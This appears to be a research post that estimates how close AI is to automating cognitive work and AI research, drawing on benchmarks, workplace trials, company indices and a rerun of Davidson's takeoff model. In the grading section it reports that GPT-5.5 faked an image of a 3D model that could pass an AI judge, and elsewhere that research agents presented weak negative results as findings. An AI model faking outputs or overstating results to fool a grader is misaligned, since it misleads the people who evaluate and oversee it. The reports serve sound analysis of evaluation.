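Self-driving was further behind, and the gap was growing. Its horizon doubled about every 20 months, while the software horizon doubled every four. Driving counts as a cognitive task in Davidson's sense, so a domain like this can keep full automation from coming sooner even as AI improves quickly elsewhere. However, METR had to use a different method for the driving data and covered only one company's system.

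METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over "several orders of magnitude". If that means a factor of 1,000, the equivalent spread in compute is 4.3 OOMs with an exponent of 0.694 and 5.5 with an exponent of 0.55. This is close to Davidson's guess of five for differences between domains, but it rests on METR's expectation rather than a measurement. The available benchmarks omit most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

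Mertens and colleagues found that models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, whereas newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. If size mostly helps with easy work, more physical compute alone will lower the thresholds of the hardest tasks less than Davidson's scale implies, and developers will depend more on new methods.

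### Engineering without the research judgement

AI research includes both work that is easy to grade and work that is very hard to grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on the hard-to-grade kind with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave the agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then had one or more of the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't find the result online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

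They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credits for experiments. Before the results were known, collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

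The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six.

The two agents started with ideas similar to the original authors'. They tested those ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

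The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than changing their approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Even so, a lack of programming skill or computing power does not easily explain the result. It suggests that directing research has a much higher threshold than carrying it out, at least for the kind of original research these conferences reward. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the companies'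 progress depends on such research rather than on improving a known measure.

### The case for domain-by-domain progress

There are two ways to interpret this unevenness. One treats it as evidence of a wide spread of thresholds, which developers must bring down one domain at a time. The argument has three premises:

1. Training mainly improves the kinds of work it covers.
2. Much of the remaining work is hard to grade, so training on it takes more compute or more human effort.
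3. The economy contains many such kinds of work.

The contrast between FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index is consistent with the claim that training mainly improves performance on similar work. So are the results of *OSWorld 2.0*, where the two leading models had different strengths. GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that needed visual precision, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that tested when to ask the user a question, though there were only six of these. If one general ability determined performance, the stronger model should have done better on both kinds of task.

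But Mertens and colleagues' results count against a strict version of the claim. Newer models improved by similar amounts in nearly all job families, including ones that developers are unlikely to have targeted individually. Some ability clearly transfers, but this narrows the gap only if it helps with the hardest tasks more than with the easiest fifth.

There is better evidence for the difficulty of grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model. Training a model against a judge like this would partly teach it to fool the judge.

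Some unstructured work is easier to grade. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. The AI reviews in the research experiment might also be useful for training, but both papers were poor, so the reviewers could have been rejecting everything. If automated graders become reliable across most professional work, training could spread to it quickly, and the domain-by-domain argument would be much weaker.

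### The case for a few missing abilities

The other interpretation is that a small number of missing abilities hold back many tasks at once. It makes these claims:

1. Agents fail in similar ways at very different kinds of work.
2. These failures have a few common causes, such as an inability to learn on the job and poor reliability.
3. An advance that removed one of those causes would help wherever it applied.
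4. No other obstacle would then keep the same tasks out of reach.

There is good evidence that agents fail in similar ways across different kinds of work. In both office workflows and research projects, they lost track of instructions and failed to notice or act on their own mistakes. In the freelance projects, they tended to be too optimistic about their work, so the Center for AI Safety added a separate critic.

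Similar failures can have different causes, however. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the research agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or became stuck on an early belief. An agent might skip checks in an expense claim because nobody trained it to make them, and skip them in research because it couldn't tell a good result from a bad one.

Learning on the job is the clearest example of an ability that could help almost everywhere. A new employee who files a claim wrongly gets corrected and usually remembers the correction. Today's models can keep notes, but their parameters normally stay fixed while they work, so lasting improvement depends on the developer training them again. If a system could keep learning from corrections, each employer could teach it local rules and unusual cases, and developers would no longer have to train models for every kind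 of work.

Reliability could have a similarly broad effect because errors compound over a long job. A job with 20 steps succeeds 36% of the time if each step independently has a 95% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each has a 99% chance. A small improvement in reliability across tasks could therefore make many long jobs practical at about the same time. The low partial credit in *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that compounding errors aren't the whole problem, since agents often missed much of a workflow instead of making a single mistake near the end.

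The claim that no other obstacle remains is the weakest. METR reports that 75% of failed examples on the first OSWorld benchmark were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. Accurate clicking looked like the one missing skill holding back a whole domain, and models have since largely mastered it. The longer workflows then exposed failures to track hidden information, which the two-minute tasks had hardly tested. A system that learned on the job might likewise lack something that nobody can see yet.

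The ten invented tasks illustrate what this view implies for compute. After training on checkable work, their start point is 10^30 and their end point is 10^36. Suppose that learning on the job becomes possible at 10^34, and that this is all AI needs for negotiation, research and management. The thresholds for those three tasks then drop to 10^34, the same as the brochure's. AI can do 60% of the work at 10^33 and all of it at 10^34. The gap narrows from six OOMs to four, and AI becomes able to do the last 40% of tasks within a single OOM.

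The last part of the gap could close quickly even if the whole gap is fairly wide. This rapid change might come after a long period of slow progress, especially if the missing ability needs a new idea and not just more compute. An observer would get little warning of it from the share of tasks AI could already perform.

### What would distinguish them

The most direct test is whether improvement in one kind of work carries over to kinds the developer didn't train on. A developer could take two copies of a model and use only software tasks to train one of them to remember corrections and check its work. Both copies would then attempt graphic design, office workflows and unpublished research questions with the same inference budget. If weakness in shared abilities is the obstacle, the trained copy should improve in all of these areas, and most where it was weakest. If progress happens separately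 in each domain, it should improve mainly at software.

Published scores are only weak evidence on this, because successive models differ in size, data, training and the tools around them. Between the launch of the Remote Labor Index and Fable 5's result, the odds of success on it rose about sevenfold. On the 1.5-hour text tasks, success rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters, only a 1.6-fold increase in the odds. Hard projects may therefore be catching up, but the periods and set-ups differ, and developers may have trained specifically for such projects.

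Results for each of the 23 kinds of freelance work in the index would be more informative. If successive models improved at music, architecture and animation together, without separate training for each, that would be good evidence of a shared obstacle and a reason to lower the end point. If one field improved sharply while the others stayed the same, the remaining thresholds would still be far apart.

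## What workplace trials and records of use show

Tests on sample tasks do not show whether AI has reached the start point of the gap, because Davidson's 20% refers to paid work that AI could profitably take over within a year. Workplace evidence is closer to that definition because it covers work that somebody wanted done and can include the time people spend explaining tasks to AI and checking the results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where AI is unusually strong, so it is a better guide to AI research than to the economy as a whole.

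### Trials with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, about two hours long on average, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Since the developers defined the tasks before the flip, AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. The outcome was:

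change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but AI increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%. They knew their code very well, their projects had high standards, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are old models. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of AI in 2026, but the developers misjudged that effect in their own work by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports.

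METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

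Time savings can be converted into a rough estimate of the share of work AI has taken over. If AI frees 18% of a developer's time, after subtracting the time spent directing and checking it, it has taken over the equivalent of 18% of the paid work. On that basis, the follow-up's results imply a share of 4% to 18% for experienced open-source developers in late 2025, and the true figure is probably higher. The conversion is imperfect because AI can speed up a task without being able to do it alone, and people may not use AI for tasks it could do.

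### What workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people use AI for extra work that isn't worth much. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but they wouldn't have spent a week on it.

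If AI multiplies the value of someone's work by m, its contribution is equivalent to a share of 1 − 1/m of the total value. A multiplier of 1.4 gives 29%, and a multiplier of 2 gives 50%. The speed multiplier of about 3 would give 67%, which is too high if some of the work done faster has little value.

Even the value estimates may be inflated. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

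To avoid relying on memory, METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven technical staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that the agent made the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. Because staff chose which tasks to give the agent, METR treats this estimate as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain.

### A company that tried to double its output

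*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

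The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The gain was about 1.5 times under stricter controls for changes that affected everyone.

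Most of the gain seems real. Developers' extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of it, the new pull requests were larger, and the rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. There was almost no gain on the company's older code.

This is close to a test of what AI can "readily" do, because management made the change a priority, paid for the tools without usage limits, and got the result within Davidson's one-year limit. A gain of 1.5 to 2 times would correspond to a third to a half of the work involved in producing pull requests, but developers also do work that never appears in one. He and colleagues regard the company as an upper bound rather than a typical case. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to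 start using AI.

### Why more code produces so little extra software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also measured later stages of production. Using data from more than 100,000 developers, they matched GitHub users who had adopted AI tools one-to-one with similarly active users in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

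| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps were appearing across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but that total use of new apps in the three months after release had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

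Suppose a release takes ten hours of work: four writing code and six deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and publishing. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the release takes 6.4 hours and the same people can produce 56% more releases. If writing the code took no time, they could produce only 67% more. Amdahl's law describes this limit. Anthropic encountered it when Claude started producing code faster than staff could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

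The example assumes that people can move the time they save to the other steps. If they can't, the limit is tighter. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of output from the stage before and human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. For a single stage in which both inputs matter equally, the formula is:

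output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

Suppose code and human effort have equal weights, and code, effort and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. But if code rose to 2.8 and AI also doubled the capacity of the human stage, for example by reviewing code reliably, output would reach about 2.3. The equal weights are only an illustration, since Demirer and colleagues' model has several stages.

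A small increase in releases therefore doesn't show that AI can do few software tasks, since AI might be able to do half of a developer's work while the other half holds back the final product. Davidson's definition would still count the half that AI can do. But the small increase supports his argument for a late start point, that partial automation can have little practical effect until AI also handles the steps around it.

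### How much code AI writes

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Other measures give very different figures.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, ran it on more than 30 million GitHub commits, and found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traces of AI in 17% of pull requests to the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. This figure is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace.

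| Source | What it counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-created, at the end of the study | About 90% |
| Anthropic | Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions on GitHub in the US | 29% |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Pull requests with traceable AI use | At least 17% |
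| The Next Web | All public GitHub commits, Claude Code only | 4.5% |

None of these figures is a task share in Davidson's sense, because a person still chooses what to build, explains it and checks the code, and employers pay for that time too. Output per developer at He and colleagues' company roughly doubled, but it would have risen tenfold if writing 90% of the code meant doing 90% of the work.

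The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, and the earlier trials suggest it could be much lower.

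### How much AI research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is closer to a task share. It rates research and engineering tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

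Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but no area reached AL5.

The 26% could overstate or understate what AI can readily perform. It could be too high because someone still supervises the work that Claude leads. The index may also count work that nobody would have done without AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based the index on recent work records such as Slack messages, and those records include such tasks. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but the company would probably never have assigned anyone to do it. The 26% could be too low because the index measures how staff use Claude now, and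 they could probably hand over more if they had a year to reorganise around it.

At OpenAI, agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successes. If the 35% includes the tasks where people helped, agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks alone. Some of the interventions may have been brief corrections that left most of the task to AI.

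Epoch AI examined contributions to the code repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the third quarter of 2025, 7% of contributors' working days produced changes that Epoch estimated would have taken an engineer at least 12 hours. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had risen to 25%. Over the same period, the share of days producing work estimated at 24 hours or more rose from 0.7% to 8.2%. Epoch doesn't treat this as proof that AI caused the increase, because it had no direct comparison with engineers working without AI.

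### When people are still the better buy

None of these measures compares the cost of AI with the cost of a person. For research tasks with a measurable goal, METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an agent and spending on people bring the same improvement. An agent brings more improvement than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The measurement takes three steps:

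1. METR estimates what progress costs when people do the work. Two frequent contributors' answers implied about 16 hours of labour for each 1% improvement in speed, or roughly $2,500.
2. Agents try to improve a recent record while METR tracks how much they spend on tokens and experiments. METR ran six attempts, and in most of them experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost.
3. METR finds the budget at which the agents' improvement falls behind what people would have achieved with the same money.

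The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At the human rate, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.2%.

Running the agent again with another $3,000 wouldn't necessarily bring the same gain. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent can quickly pick those within its reach but needs help with the rest. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

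That may explain why results from similar tasks differ so much. In Anthropic's standard test, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic's starting code presumably had many easy improvements left, whereas contestants had already spent a long time finding the easy ones in NanoGPT. Much of the work at a leading AI company probably falls between these two cases.

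The expenditure horizon covers only agents working alone, and a person with an agent might do much better than either alone. METR's set-up also let agents run expensive experiments inefficiently, although METR doubts that greater efficiency would change the result much. If agents kept their advantage at any budget, there would be no horizon, and by many definitions AI research would be automated, provided the same held for the rest of the work.

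Choosing what to work on has no score to optimise. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher using Claude had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. The increase suggests that models are getting better at choosing directions, even though conference reviewers had rejected both papers in the shadow evaluation. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when they had chosen poorly.

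### What revenue implies about the whole economy

Davidson's definition also allows a check in dollars. If 20% of cognitive tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year, as he estimates, then 1% is worth about $500 billion. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a significant economic impact as AI adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, which would correspond to 10% of tasks.

In August 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and in September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and nobody had audited the figures. Together they come to about $135 billion:

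$135 billion ÷ $500 billion per 1% ≈ 0.3% of cognitive tasks

AI revenue doesn't measure what AI can do, because customers usually pay much less than the work is worth to them. If a firm pays $5 for work that would have cost it $100, only the $5 appears in AI revenue. If customers got $3 of work for each dollar they paid, AI would be doing 0.8% of cognitive tasks, and at $10 of work, 2.7%. For AI to be doing 20%, they would have to get $74.

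That ratio is plausible for a short translation or a routine email but far too high for the office workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*, where each completed workflow cost about as much as a well-paid person would charge. The total omits other AI companies, which lowers the estimate, but includes spending on homework, entertainment and unsuccessful business experiments, which raises it.

Revenue also depends on how many firms have adopted AI, while Davidson asks what they could adopt within a year if they made it a priority. He warns that economic effects may appear long after AI gains the abilities that cause them. In software, where adoption has gone furthest, surveys cited by He and colleagues found that over 70% of developers used AI every day in 2026. Yet even a company that supplied unlimited tools and set a clear target needed ten months to double its measured output. A hospital or a bank with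 old software, strict rules and private data would probably take longer to begin. Under Davidson's definition, such delays count against AI's ability only if making the changes would take more than a year.

Low revenue is fairly good evidence that AI hasn't yet taken over a large share of paid work, but only weak evidence about how much it could take over. Anthropic tries to estimate ability more directly in its Economic Index report of January 2026. For each occupation, it weights the tasks by their importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeds at them. Claude could do much of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer. Weighting such results by pay across all occupations would come close to Davidson's measure, provided someone also checked the cost and the time needed for adoption.

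### How much work AI can readily perform today

Without a direct measurement, we have to estimate the share for the whole economy from two rough quantities, the fraction of all pay that goes to digital work and the fraction of that work AI can readily perform. Suppose that 30% to 40% of pay goes to work people do mainly on a computer. This excludes nursing, driving, teaching, repairs and most face-to-face management. AI can help with some of the paperwork in these jobs, but most of the pay is for decisions people make on the spot.

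Within digital work, 10% is a cautious figure. Agents completed about a fifth of long office workflows and a sixth of freelance projects, though some of those successes cost too much to be worthwhile. The upper figure of 40% assumes that AI will affect most digital work about as much as it affected software development at He and colleagues' company. That assumption is generous, because software is easier to check than most digital work and developers are used to changing their tools.

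low estimate: 30% × 10% = 3%
high estimate: 40% × 40% = 16%

About 3% to 15% of cognitive tasks is therefore a reasonable range for late 2026, and the lower half is more likely because it doesn't require other office work to follow software so closely. AI has probably not reached 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, although the assumptions are too rough to rule it out. If it hasn't, the start point is above the 10^29 to 10^31 effective FLOP estimated for the best models of mid-2026, which is consistent with Davidson's figure of 10^32.

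For AI research at the leading companies, the range is about 15% to 40%. OpenAI's figure of under 18% for longer tasks completed without help supports the lower end, as do the short expenditure horizons and the weak results on original research. Anthropic's 26% falls near the middle. The upper end would be right only if staff handed over considerably more work than they do today, or if the more optimistic survey answers were roughly right. AI research has therefore probably reached 20% at one or two companies, well before the wider economy.

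## The 2023 model run again with newer inputs

In early 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with newer data, and the predicted date of full automation moved from 2040 to about 2030. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses the rerun to evaluate Davidson's model and the Bio Anchors forecast behind it. The date is earlier because effective compute grows faster and full automation requires much less of it. Crox's central scenario keeps Davidson's width for the gap between partial and full automation.

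### What Crox changed

With Davidson's original settings, the effective compute of the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Crox replaced this with Epoch AI's estimates, in which physical compute grew by a factor of four to five a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grew by a factor of about 12 a year, or just over one order of magnitude.

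The model has a setting for research effort but none for algorithmic progress. It turns each doubling of effort into 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so Crox had to make effort grow 2.4-fold a year for efficiency to triple each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

He also lowered the end point from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, in three steps:

1. He put the best models of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3 × 10^25 physical operations, and algorithmic progress since 2022, his baseline year, multiplied that by about 16. For o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet he guessed the size of the model from the price of using it.
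2. He judged that companies could use these models to automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and took 2.5% as his central figure.
3. He added Davidson's distances, which are two OOMs from 1% to 20% of tasks and four more from 20% to 100%. From 2.5%, about 5.3 OOMs remain.

The 2.5% figure is mostly a judgement. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, the models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers who had worked for four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. But with more time, people improved much more than the models did, and a benchmark score can't be converted into a share of researchers' paid work.

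With Davidson's distances, a share of 1% puts the end point at about 10^33 and a share of 10% puts it at about 3 × 10^31. A tenfold disagreement over what the models could do moves the end point by only 1.5 OOMs.

Crox reports how each change affects the date:

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower end point only | 2032 |
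| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2040 date in the first row comes from a single run. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median crossing of 3.6 years when the inputs vary. Crox didn't repeat that simulation. His headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, so it has no probability attached.

In the rerun, going from 20% to 100% automation takes two to three years, compared with four under the old settings. AI research speeds up very little until AI can do more than 80% of it. Effective compute then jumps by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, with about three quarters of that growth coming after full automation. The model probably overestimates this jump because it leaves out the time needed to train and release each new system.

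### The width Crox kept

Only Crox's two outer scenarios change the distance between partial and full automation. Each width in the table is the distance from automating 1% of tasks to automating 100%.

| Scenario | Share of AI research, late 2024 | Width in OOMs | Growth in compute and algorithms | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Slows modestly | 2027–2028 |
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | Keeps its pace | End of 2026 |
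| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Slows sharply | About 2035 |

Four of the central scenario's six OOMs lie between 20% and 100%, as in Davidson's estimate. Crox moved both ends of the gap down by about 3.7 OOMs, from 10^32 and 10^36 to roughly 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32. If the outer scenarios divide their widths in the same proportion, their gaps above 20% are 3 and 5.3 OOMs. Crox chose the outer widths rather than measuring them. He used the narrower one to lower the end point without assuming that AI could already do an implausible amount, and the wider one to represent a long tail of hard tasks.

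He got his end point by adding an assumed width to the position of current models, so it isn't evidence about the width. With the same start point and a gap of two OOMs, full automation would need 2 × 10^30. With a gap of eight OOMs, it would need 2 × 10^36, which is about where Davidson had put it. Late-2024 models' ability to do 2.5% of AI research is consistent with all of these widths.

Davidson expected the gap to be narrower if the end point was lower. On his figures, a 3.7 OOM drop in the end point should narrow the gap by 0.6 to 1.2 OOMs. In Crox's method, that narrowing would lower the end point by a further 0.6 to 1.2 OOMs.

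Crox's 2.5% also needs a correction in the other direction, because it is a share of AI research, while Davidson's gap concerns all cognitive tasks. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do 20% of AI research can do about 6% of tasks in the wider economy. If the same ratio held in 2024, AI models could do less than 1% of the economy's tasks, and the end point would be about 0.8 OOMs higher.

The time it takes to go from 20% to 100% automation also depends on which work is measured. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years for the whole economy, and about a 30% chance for AI research alone. The chance is lower for AI research because it reaches 20% earlier, when AI is contributing less to its own improvement.

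### Why the old forecasts of algorithmic progress were too low

Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, and Davidson both expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the gain at 200% a year, which is the threefold yearly improvement that Crox used. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of computation, and that most of their error came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

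Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They retrained six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose by close to 70% a year.

Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark like this one but not on AI that would transform the economy, because nobody had built any. Such AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other main inputs.

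Over ten years, progress of 30% a year adds 1.1 OOMs of effective compute, 70% adds 2.3 and 200% adds 4.8. So Cotra started from data that were too low, and then, out of caution, halved them on a logarithmic scale.

Alexander thinks the data were low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found the best savings, while frontier AI still had plenty of room for improvement. He cites later research in which the measured rate of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. If that is right, the threefold rate for language models may not apply to the last tasks AI learns either. Cotra's worry about work that researchers can't optimise directly still seems reasonable for management or original research.

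The sources disagree about the size of the total error. Alexander puts the growth rate in the old forecasts at 3.6 times a year and the corrected rate at 10.7, while Crox puts them at 2.5 and 12. Algorithms explain about three quarters of the shortfall in OOMs on Alexander's numbers and about half on Crox's. Both corrected rates come to roughly one OOM a year, so the disagreement makes little difference to the crossing speed.

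Faster algorithmic progress also raises the end point in Crox's second change, because it places the models of late 2024 further along the scale and the end point moves with them. At a tenfold gain a year, the upper end of the more defensible estimates, those models would be about 1.3 OOMs higher and full automation would need about 4 × 10^33 effective FLOP. It would still arrive sooner, because the remaining distance stays at 5.3 OOMs and AI would cover it faster.

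### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Crox sketched each year of his central scenario and called the sketches highly speculative. He expected AI to be able to automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025. METR's follow-up trial implied a share of 4% to 18% for experienced open-source developers around that time, so his figure looks about right, although programming is only part of research.

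He expected revenue at the leading companies to grow three- to tenfold during 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), which is near the bottom of his range.

Crox also thought Anthropic would probably reach AI Safety Level 3, its category for models that raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on their own. Anthropic applied that level's protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But the relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Greenblatt notes in a shortform post that it is meant to be somewhat conservative. The forecast's success is therefore weak evidence about automation.

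Two of his expectations for 2025 were wrong. He thought gains from reinforcement learning would start to slow after o3, but the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 14 points a year until at least September 2026. In his rerun of the model, he also expected the leading system of 2025 to use about ten times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 used roughly that much, but the more capable GPT-5 probably used less.

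With three months left in 2026, the main forecast for the year is on track. Crox expected AI to be able to automate at least 20% of AI research, and evidence from the leading companies suggests 15% to 40%. He also wrote of 30% "cognitive automation" that year. If he meant the whole economy, that is at least twice the 3% to 15% that workplace evidence supports.

The surge in investment that Davidson predicted has arrived, but it has not reached the trillions of dollars a year he had in mind. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

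The mass layoffs he expected in some industries are harder to find. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no general loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Crox later conceded that he had set costs too low. In his 2027 scenario, companies train their best models in data centres that cost about $10 billion. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. If a single training run takes only about 6% of a company's compute budget, a company that can afford the run can't necessarily afford the whole programme.

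The aggressive scenario has already failed. In it, AI would match or beat people on nearly every benchmark from 2024 or earlier by about the end of 2025, including the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and revenue would rise tenfold in 2025. The failure is weak evidence against a narrow gap, because the scenario also assumed that 2024 models could do 10% of AI research and that growth wouldn't slow, and either of those assumptions could have been the mistake instead.

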